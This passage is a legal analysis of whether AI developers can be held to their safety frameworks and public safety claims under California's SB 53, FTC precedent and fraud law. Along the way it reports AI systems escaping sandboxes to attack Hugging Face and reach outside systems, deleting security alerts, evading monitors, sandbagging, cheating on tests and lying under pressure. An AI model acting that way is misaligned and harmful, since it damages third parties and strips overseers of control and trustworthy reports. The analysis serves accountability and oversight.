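An enforcer would have the easiest case against a company that drops a promise but keeps advertising it. If an Anthropic sales page had still promised a pause on February 25, 2026, it would have misdescribed the company's current policy, and a reservation of rights would not have been a defense. Critics have not reported such a page. Version 3.0 repeats the old commitment, but only in a changelog entry dated October 2024, which should not mislead anyone.

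### Gateway Learning and quiet changes to terms

The FTC has dealt with changed promises mostly in privacy cases. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programs, had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting marketers this information, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children, and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this.

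In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway of making a false promise about sharing information, unfairly applying its new policy to information collected under the old one, and failing to tell customers about the change as it had said it would. Gateway settled, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreeing not to apply such changes to information it had already collected without customers' consent.

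In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that it might bring similar cases against them. For instance, a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrites its terms so that it can train its models on customer data it already holds.

Some of this applies to safety frameworks. If a developer stops using a safeguard in April but doesn't edit its framework until June, the framework's description of its practice is false for two months, as Gateway's privacy policy was. A developer that promises to announce changes and then hides one also does what Gateway allegedly did. Of the changes in the table, OpenAI's unlisted one comes closest to the quiet edits the FTC warned about, though OpenAI published the new text for anyone to compare.

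The rule against applying new terms to old data does not suit safety frameworks well. Gateway's customers handed over their children's details because they relied on its promise, and they could not take those details back. A change to a safety framework usually governs future models, and a subscriber who dislikes it can cancel. The nearest equivalent to Gateway's customers would be someone who relied on the pause pledge and committed something they could not easily recover, such as a business that prepaid for a year or a researcher who moved across the country to join the company.

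The remedy in Gateway, asking each customer for consent, would not work here either, because a developer cannot ask everyone whom a pathogen might kill. The people exposed to a weakened safeguard are mostly not customers, and they cannot avoid the danger by canceling a service. Their inability to avoid it seems to support calling the change unfair, but the FTC would also have to show that the change caused substantial injury or was likely to, which is very hard to do for a disaster that has not happened.

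### Who would have cared, and what the companies knew

Few customers had a selfish reason to object when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have withdrawn a model that it could not make safe enough, so a business that ran its operations on Claude might well have preferred the new policy. To prove materiality, an enforcer would have to find customers who knew of the pledge and chose Claude partly because of it.

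The pledge mattered more to employees and to people deciding whether to support the company. In the LessWrong discussion, one critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that such claims probably had some truth, but that he had seen few "tangible specifics" about who promised what and who relied on it. A plaintiff would need to provide those specifics.

Karnofsky's account is probably the most useful public evidence of what Anthropic knew. He wrote that he began pushing for the change in February 2025. Anthropic issued new versions of its policy that March and May, and the May version still contained the pledge. Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any frontier AI company would "actually unilaterally pause" to a significant degree because of a policy like this. If the executives who controlled the policy already believed this in May 2025, they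 published a promise they did not expect to keep, which is close to promissory fraud.

Karnofsky was giving his personal views in 2026, and an employee's campaign against a rule does not show that the company has no intention of following it. The campaign took a year, and he described it as a "very long and effortful process". Anthropic had also spent heavily on ASL-3 safeguards because the policy required them. Board minutes and early drafts of version 3.0 would be much better evidence of whether the leadership had given up on the pledge before May 2025.

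OpenAI's timing also looks awkward, because it restated its old rule on Critical models in February 2025, about two months before replacing it. But OpenAI had first published the rule in December 2023, so this was not the kind of hasty repudiation listed in *Tenzer*. The February statement would be a half-truth only if OpenAI had already decided to drop the rule and readers would have taken the statement as an assurance about the future.

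Under the general law, neither company's changes would support a strong fraud claim without internal documents. California's attorney general could more plausibly bring a consumer claim over the pause pledge than over a footnote about insiders, because more of the public had heard of the pledge.

### Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, but the pledge was not in Anthropic's compliance document for the law. On December 19, 2025, the company published that document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, becoming the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI models; and loss of control. It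 also describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic stated that it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

The Midas Project argues that this arrangement leaves the stronger promises outside the law. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Gallagher writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. In February 2026, about two months after publishing the framework, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise from the voluntary policy, which supports the Midas Project's argument. In December it had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned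 quietly". Anthropic abandoned the pledge openly, but in doing so it was following its own publication rules.

The best reply is that a legal duty to keep every voluntary promise would discourage companies from making ambitious ones. If each sentence of the Responsible Scaling Policy could have cost Anthropic $1 million, its lawyers might have removed the pause pledge years earlier. Gallagher also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of prescribed standards as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to get them right. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, all of which the compliance framework covers.

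This reply justifies having two documents, but it doesn't answer Gallagher's main complaint, which is that SB 53 lets companies make the binding one weak.

### Lying about a voluntary policy

Gallagher's argument is about broken promises, and keeping a policy voluntary protects a company much less when it lies than when it breaks a promise. Anthropic could argue that SB 53's ban on false statements about compliance does not cover a false claim about following the Responsible Scaling Policy, because that policy is not its framework under the statute. But the law's ban on false statements about risk is not tied to any particular document.

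Suppose a developer's voluntary policy promises filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. The developer reports that the filters check every conversation with its frontier model, although staff have switched them off for several large customers. That report is a false statement about managing catastrophic risk, even if the document the developer wrote for SB 53 doesn't mention the filters.

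In a footnote to its new policy, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, such as existential threats, and not as any statute defines it. The footnote should make little difference to this result, because the ban depends on what a statement is about, not on how the company defines its terms. A biological attack that threatened humanity, for example, would also kill more than 50 people. The footnote might help Anthropic with a risk that the statute does not list, such as AI research that moves so fast it upsets the balance of power between countries.

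The ban may also apply to the old pledge, because the 2025 policy remained in force for nearly eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The pledge was mainly about what Anthropic would do later, when its models became more dangerous. If Anthropic had already decided in January 2026 to drop it, the state could therefore argue that leaving it on the website was misleading.

Anthropic would reply that it accurately described the rule then in force, and that a company does not make a new statement each day it leaves an old page online. It could add that the decision was not final until the board approved it. SB 53 does not settle whether leaving a page up counts as making a statement, so the state would take a considerable risk by bringing this claim.

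### What the 30-day rule would have caught

SB 53 provides for changes to safety frameworks, requiring developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025) notes that developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year.

If the rule had applied to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would have met it in February 2026 by publishing the new text and the reasons for it on the same day. Anthropic would probably have met it in March 2025 too, because the changelog gave a reason for dropping the ASL-4 commitment and the statute does not require companies to highlight changes.

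The rule also would not have prevented Anthropic from changing the security standard before the launch of Claude Opus 4. The company explained the change in one paragraph of its changelog, which would probably have satisfied the rule. Anthropic could even have waited until June 13, 2025 to publish the change, three weeks after people started using the model.

OpenAI's revision is the one most likely to have broken the rule. OpenAI gave reasons for moving persuasion out of its framework, and persuasion is mostly outside the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. But OpenAI also dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models, and those tests help show whether a determined attacker could get dangerous help from a model. If dropping that promise was a material change and OpenAI published no justification within 30 days, California could have sought a penalty without proving that anyone was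 deceived. The state would first have had to notice the change, and it took a former employee who knew the old version well to do that.

Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic showed more integrity by openly giving up its pledge than it would have by "silently changing the RSP right before a release". SB 53 would allow either, as long as the company disclosed the change within 30 days.

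## Models released in alleged breach of the developer's own framework

A developer that neither follows its framework nor rewrites it can still argue that the disputed rule never applied to the model. OpenAI and xAI have both done so. SB 53's good-faith exception does not excuse a breach caused by an honest misreading of the framework, but it may excuse the developer's later public statement that it complied.

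### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed clause

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in that category. But OpenAI could not rule out that it did, because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks.

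A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards that follow from a High rating. One line for cybersecurity reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", applies this to "large-scale internal deployment", and cites an appendix with examples. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and internal deployment means use by the company's own staff. The clause therefore concerns what OpenAI did with the model on its own computers, possibly well before February 5.

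According to the risk column, a model that can get around OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI later relied on the quoted phrase. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI did not claim to have met the misalignment standard. It had been monitoring its staff's use of coding models for five months, but checked the models' actions only afterward. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this was not adequate for the safeguards report its framework calls for, but argued that no such report was necessary. It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that its "intended meaning" was that a model needs these safeguards when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with"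 long-range autonomy.

Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

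Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was unconvinced and wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Two other outside readers, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

OpenAI might have argued that SB 53 did not make the Preparedness Framework binding, but Nolan reports only a dispute over what the framework meant. OpenAI did not publish its separate compliance document until May.

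### Which reading fits the text better

The phrase about autonomy appears only in the column that explains the danger, and the safeguards column contains no such condition. Suppose a laboratory's safety chart lists the risk as "these fumes, in conjunction with poor ventilation, can cause fainting" and the precaution as "wear a mask". A worker who leaves the mask off because the ventilation seems good has still broken the rule, even though they may understand its purpose.

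OpenAI's best argument is that its framework links safeguards to risks. To choose safeguards, OpenAI first identifies the "plausible ways" the harm could occur in the planned deployment. OpenAI could say that this particular harm is not plausible if a model cannot act alone for long. The column's heading also calls its contents "guidelines".

Some scholarship supports reading the framework as weaker than it looks. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, studied which actions the document demands and which it only encourages, and reached the conclusion stated in their title. Their reading would help OpenAI against a claim of breach, but a company that had told the public what it "requires" would probably not want to argue in court that it had required nothing.

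The critics' strongest evidence is the appendix that the clause cites. It lists five claims OpenAI could make to show that it is adequately protected against a misaligned model. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", supported by evaluations of long-range autonomy that "show the model cannot act autonomously". This suggests that a High cyber rating always obliges OpenAI to make a case for safety and that a lack of autonomy is one way to make it, whereas OpenAI reads the clause as requiring no case when a model lacks autonomy.

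The critics' position implies that OpenAI needed evaluations showing that the model lacked autonomy, while OpenAI's position seems to imply that it needed only an absence of evidence that the model had it.

Still, OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity as a defense. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted on LessWrong in April 2025, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but that long-range autonomy "may be the crucial capability" and the framework was "unclear" on this. However, it also described the safeguards as "only clearly triggered by cyber capabilities", which is closer to the critics' reading. OpenAI had also promised "clearer operational guidance" when it announced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

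The critics' reading therefore seems better, but OpenAI's is arguable.

### Whether the model lacked long-range autonomy

Even by its own reading of its framework, OpenAI complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line.

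Other results in the card suggest considerable autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks indicated "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model set off security alerts, then deleted them using a key it had found in a log file. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

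There was also contrary evidence from the security company Irregular, which tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage cyber operations. The model completed none of them. When it stopped early in Irregular's other challenges, this was often because it had asked for hints or given up, despite instructions not to.

OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. The two abilities overlap a great deal. One way for a model to reach High is to automate "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", and OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. It is hard to see how OpenAI could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy if it could not rule out High cybersecurity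 ability.

OpenAI could reply that automating an attack on a simulated network for a few hours is much easier than running a long campaign against real defenders and perhaps having to deceive people. The distinction is fair, but to rely on it OpenAI needed a test that could measure the difference.

### How courts read unclear rules

SB 53 does not specify how a court should interpret a framework. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California also still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. Courts have long experience with other documents that companies write and then interpret themselves, but do not treat all of them alike.

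Contract law usually resolves an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Under California's Civil Code, if other methods of interpretation leave a term uncertain, courts must interpret it against the party that caused the uncertainty. A safety framework is not a contract with the public, but the reason for the rule still applies, because OpenAI wrote the clause and could have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column. If a court applied this approach and found the two readings equally good, it would rule against OpenAI.

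Courts defer more to companies' interpretations of employee benefit plans. In *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), the US Supreme Court accepted that courts should defer to a plan administrator's interpretation if the plan gives the administrator discretion to interpret its terms. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the Court added that judges should weigh the conflict of interest when the same company decides claims and pays them.

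A court that borrowed the rules on benefit plans would have little reason to defer to OpenAI. OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group the final decision "in cases of ambiguity about whether a model is covered" by the Preparedness Framework, but nobody disputes that the framework covered GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework has no similar provision about which safeguards a covered model needs. There is also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them.

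In *Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, allegedly overcharged the government by reporting their full retail prices as their "usual and customary" prices, although many customers paid less. A lower court had excused them because a reasonable company could have read the ambiguous phrase their way. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that liability under the fraud law at issue depended on what the companies believed when they submitted their claims, not on an interpretation their lawyers thought of later.

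OpenAI could also argue that it is unfair to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule. Courts take this argument seriously when the government wrote the rule, since people need to know what the law demands of them. It is weaker for a company that wrote the rule itself and could have changed it at any time.

### Whether "confident in our compliance" was a false statement

If the critics read the clause correctly, OpenAI failed to comply with its framework as soon as its staff began using the model on a large scale without the safeguards, assuming this happened after SB 53 took effect. The state would not need to prove that OpenAI said anything false, but it would need to prove that the model used enough computing power to count as a frontier model, or persuade a court that the framework binds OpenAI for smaller models too.

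OpenAI's statement of confidence is much harder to challenge. SB 53's ban covers statements about compliance with the framework, and OpenAI spoke of compliance with the law, though a court would probably reject that distinction because the law requires OpenAI to follow its framework. The statement was also an opinion. If OpenAI sincerely held it based on an arguable reading that a neutral reviewer had partly recognized ten months earlier, it would have a good claim to the exception. OpenAI could then be liable for the breach but not for the statement.

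That result depends on several factual claims that OpenAI made along with the opinion:

- It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. An employee's complaint about the clause from the previous summer would contradict this.
- It described its reading as the "intended meaning". The drafts from early 2025 should show what the authors intended. If they deleted a condition about autonomy from the safeguards column, OpenAI's account would look false.
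- Its spokesperson said that the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the lack of autonomy. Minutes would show whether the group considered the issue before the release or only after the Midas Project complained.

OpenAI strengthened its defense against a claim of deception by explaining its interpretation in the system card. Anyone who read the explanation knew that the company had not applied the misalignment safeguards and why. A reader who saw only the card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that the High rating meant "activating the associated safeguards", could have thought that it had applied them. But OpenAI made the explanation public on the first day, so it was probably not trying to hide a breach.

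The note weakens OpenAI's defense against the claim of breach. In it, OpenAI admitted that its framework's wording could reasonably suggest the safeguards were mandatory, and that its monitoring would not have met the requirement if it applied. The note also shows that OpenAI knew about the problem before the public release and went ahead anyway. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it as needed.

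OpenAI could have used that freedom to edit the clause before its staff began using the model, and then published its reasons within 30 days. The note was not a substitute, because in it OpenAI promised only to make the meaning "more explicit in future versions". OpenAI could argue that the note itself amended the framework, but that would imply that the stricter rule had applied until then.

OpenAI has been consistent. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its framework required safeguards for internal use of Astra because of the model's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in April 2025, since by September 2026 the company knew that the issue might go to court.

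A consumer claim over GPT-5.3-Codex would be difficult. If reasonable customers read the framework as the critics do, OpenAI would be responsible for that reading under the FTC's test. But the missing safeguards were for OpenAI's own systems, and a business that used the model to write code had little reason to consider them when choosing a supplier. An investor would face the same problems of reliance and loss as in a claim over OpenAI's pledge of computing power.

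In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. If Illinois's audit requirement had been in force, an independent auditor would have had to decide what the clause meant and report any material deviation.

### The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

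In May 2026, OpenAI changed which document the state can enforce by designating its new *Frontier Governance Framework* as its frontier AI framework under California law. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new framework has no equivalent of the disputed clause on misalignment safeguards, so if OpenAI skipped those safeguards today, the state would have a harder time arguing that it violated SB 53.

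The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new framework too. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the group alleged at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026. The article cites the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to the article, the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in four risk categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each. OpenAI had not published a tier for any of the three releases.

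OpenAI promises less than that in the framework. It writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also says that it tests covered models before deployment for indications that they have reached a new tier. Together, these statements come close to a promise to assign tiers internally, at least in the risk categories that have tiers.

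OpenAI does not expressly promise in the framework to publish the tiers. It commits to documenting the results of its assessments in a model report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and to publishing "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". A tier would be an obvious detail to include, but OpenAI can reasonably argue that test results also count as details.

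Readers can largely work out the tier themselves for two of the four categories, because OpenAI copied much of the wording from the Preparedness Framework.

| Risk category | Tiers in the new framework | What OpenAI's published ratings imply |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three; the top two closely match High and Critical | Tier 2 for GPT-5.6, Tier 3 for Astra |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three; the top two match High and Critical for biological and chemical threats | Tier 2 for GPT-5.6 |
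| Harmful manipulation | None set out | Nothing |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Very little |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates all three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. Leaving out the words "Tier 2" probably did not mislead anyone who compared the documents. OpenAI also could not have assigned a tier for manipulation, because it had not defined any.

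The serious part of the allegation therefore concerns loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. The Preparedness Framework has no close equivalent to the new framework's tiers. Under the new framework, a Tier 2 model can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model could hide deliberate underperformance in adversarial tests and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Evading monitors only sometimes may not count as doing so "reliably", so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI considered Astra Tier 1 or Tier 2.

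OpenAI would reply that this information is more useful than a number. It published a long section on alignment and disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6. These disclosures are strong evidence against the charge that it hid the danger, and they may also satisfy SB 53's separate requirement to summarize risk assessments and their results.

But OpenAI also writes in the framework that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, a statement its records could disprove. If it made no such estimate for Astra, it failed to follow its framework and the statement may have been false. If it did make one, the state could ask why the transparency report included no summary of the result. The state would have a much stronger case over a missing estimate than over the missing label.

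OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and that the new framework explains how its existing practices fit specific legal requirements. Its position seems reasonable on publishing tiers, because SB 53 does not clearly require developers to publish them. The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" also gives OpenAI some discretion in assigning tiers. New York's law would leave less discretion because it demands detail.

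Having two frameworks also makes statements about compliance easier to misunderstand. If OpenAI announces that a model "met our framework", a customer may think of the stricter Preparedness Framework when OpenAI's lawyers mean the other one. The state could argue that such a statement is misleading unless OpenAI names the framework.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the limit on lying

xAI had less room to argue over wording because its rule contained a number. Gallagher reports that the framework xAI published in August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%.

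MASK first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to state something else. The 71.9% score therefore measures how often the model lied under that pressure, not in ordinary conversations. The limit applied to this test, and the model exceeded it by almost 22 percentage points, which is too much for slight measurement noise to explain.

xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher's description of the rule mentions no such exception. There is a sensible idea behind xAI's position, since a test based largely on conversation may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it edits software. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act as agents. A coding model that lies about having run a test or deleted a file can also do damage that a dishonest chatbot cannot.

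If xAI wanted to exclude coding models, it could have said so in its framework, which was a week old. Its reading is less convincing than OpenAI's, because OpenAI could at least point to words in the same row of its table. xAI might have a better textual argument in the looser "may utilize" language elsewhere in its framework, but a court would have to decide whether that language weakens a specific limit.

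The short time between publishing the framework and releasing the model is the most damaging fact for xAI under the law of 2025. If the company already had the 71.9% score and planned to release the model when it published the framework, it announced a limit it was about to exceed. That would resemble the hasty repudiation from which courts have inferred promissory fraud. xAI would argue that it had always understood the limit to cover only general-purpose models, and an email discussing the exception before the release would greatly help that defense. If xAI came up with the exception only after critics noticed the score, it would have the same problem as the pharmacies.

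A fraud plaintiff would still need to have relied on the framework and lost money. A consumer claim looks more promising here than for GPT-5.3-Codex, because programmers have an obvious interest in whether their coding assistant lies to them. California's attorney general could argue under the UCL that xAI told customers in the framework that it would not sell them a model this dishonest. The case would be stronger if xAI had used the framework in its marketing. If xAI published the score alongside the model, customers could learn the truth, but only by comparing two technical documents.

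SB 53 could not apply because xAI released the model four months before the law took effect. Had the law been in force, the state would first have had to show that the framework was binding for this model, which xAI could have contested if the model used fewer than 10^26 operations. The state could then have alleged a breach of the framework simply by comparing the model's score with the limit. xAI's explanation that the limit did not apply would have been a separate statement about compliance. To use the law's good-faith exception, xAI would have had to show a reasonable basis for claiming an exemption that its rule did not mention.

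xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. That complies with the rule as Gallagher describes it. With such a small margin, an enforcer would want to know how many times xAI ran the test, because reporting the best of several attempts could turn an accurate number into a half-truth.

### What the attorney general has said

These allegations have no legal effect under SB 53 unless California's attorney general acts on them. In February 2026, a representative told Nolan that the attorney general's office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

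The office does not appear to have taken public action over the GPT-5.3-Codex clause, the missing tiers or Grok Code Fast 1. This does not show that it accepted the companies' explanations, because it may be investigating, or it may have decided that a maximum penalty of $1 million does not justify a long dispute over the meaning of one table. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it was over the break-in at Hugging Face.

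## The 2026 lawsuits over claims about testing and containment

California alleges in its suit against OpenAI that the company assured the public it kept dangerous models under close control during testing, when hundreds of AI agents were getting out. The suit does not depend on the wording of a safety framework. Other plaintiffs have brought cases over safety, most of them about ChatGPT. No court has yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

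| Plaintiff | Defendants | Filed | Main claims | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | June 1, 2026 | Deceptive practices, fraud, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | Pending |
| Michael Lines, a ChatGPT user | OpenAI and Sam Altman | 2026 | Product liability, negligence, UCL | Pending |
| Eight other states, separately | OpenAI | October 14, 2026 | Unfounded safety claims, mainly about ChatGPT | Pending |
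| Four advocacy groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | November 12, 2026 | UCL | Response due mid-December at the earliest |
| California | OpenAI | November 16, 2026 | UCL, public nuisance | Response due mid-December at the earliest |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. The models ran as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. They escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the open internet. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models,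 datasets or applications.

OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. In a report on August 26, it acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had also compromised parts of its own research systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI could quote Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, who told reporters it was an "attack unlike anything we've seen before", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Both descriptions can be right, because a company can foresee that its models may escape without foreseeing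 that hundreds of agents will work together once they do.

### What OpenAI allegedly promised and what it allegedly did

At the start of the complaint, the state describes several assurances and sets OpenAI's conduct against them.

| What OpenAI allegedly assured the public | Conduct that California says contradicts it |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems |
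| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage | Hundreds of agents reached the internet, and agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems |
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately omitted or removed safeguards while training and testing models |

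The claim of constant oversight looks the most vulnerable. If OpenAI told the public that it always watched its tests, and agents operated outside the sandbox for weeks without anyone noticing, the claim was false even if the company believed it. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. The difference between ignoring and missing them would matter a great deal for a fraud claim, but the state does not have to prove under the UCL that OpenAI knew its statement was false.

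The allegation about removed safeguards is weaker. A developer may have a good reason to switch off a model's refusals during a test, since testers cannot measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. OpenAI could argue that isolation is the appropriate safeguard for such a test, but it would then rely more heavily on the claim that its sandboxes were secure.

The left column gives the state's paraphrases, but the case will depend on OpenAI's exact words and when it published them. For example, another lawsuit quotes OpenAI as writing that it looks for opportunities to learn by "safely testing models in secure environments with restricted capabilities." A customer could read this as a description of how OpenAI tests models, while OpenAI could say that it only described a type of research it tries to do. OpenAI could not make that argument if it had written, "Our test models cannot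 reach the internet."

The date of each assurance also matters, because an accurate description of a sandbox in 2024 did not become false when a different sandbox failed in 2026. Any assurance that OpenAI repeated in the weeks before the attack would be the most useful to the state, because the monitoring it described was already failing. Assurances from October or later could also be a problem for OpenAI, because the company disclosed early that month that some agents it used internally had been able to defeat its monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

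### The 80 losses of control

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*).

That gap does not by itself prove deception. OpenAI told a half-truth if it knew of 80 and presented the 27 as everything it had found, but probably not if it presented the 27 as examples or discovered the others later.

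It is also unclear what the 80 incidents were. Bonta's press release called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", but Rijo points out that the complaint's figure is for losses of control, only some of which are described as attacks on outsiders. Some may have been minor and confined to OpenAI's own computers, but the state alleges that others involved unauthorized access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

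The number of tests matters too. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 tests would contradict a claim of strict control, while 80 in a million would be closer to the occasional failure a reasonable reader might expect. The state alleges that OpenAI has refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents, so it may not know how many tests there were either. It made its allegations "based on information and belief", the standard phrase for facts a plaintiff has not yet been able to confirm.

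### OpenAI's answer and what California must still prove

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company said it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also denied stonewalling, saying it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

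OpenAI is right that others have had similar problems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had also disclosed models that left their test environments to cheat. This could help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than the industry's. But it is a poor defense to the deception claim, because if nobody can reliably contain these models, OpenAI had more reason not to promise that it could. The steps OpenAI took after July may persuade a court that less needs fixing, but they do not affect whether its earlier assurances were accurate.

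California must still connect those assurances to OpenAI's business. It alleges that they misled customers and the public. A customer who gives an OpenAI agent access to company files would clearly care whether OpenAI can control its agents. OpenAI would answer that the July models were experimental, that no customer was using them, and that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

The state must also prove how many violations there were. It seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. If a court somehow treated each of 80 losses of control as a violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted a violation for each Californian who saw one misleading assurance, and if a million people saw it, the maximum would be $5 billion. The complaint treats the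 two defendants as one, so California will also have to show what each did.

The public nuisance claim covers substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that a community shares, and it does not require a false statement. The state argues that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet. Safety claims can still be relevant. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But those companies were advertising the hazardous product, whereas OpenAI was not selling the tests at issue.

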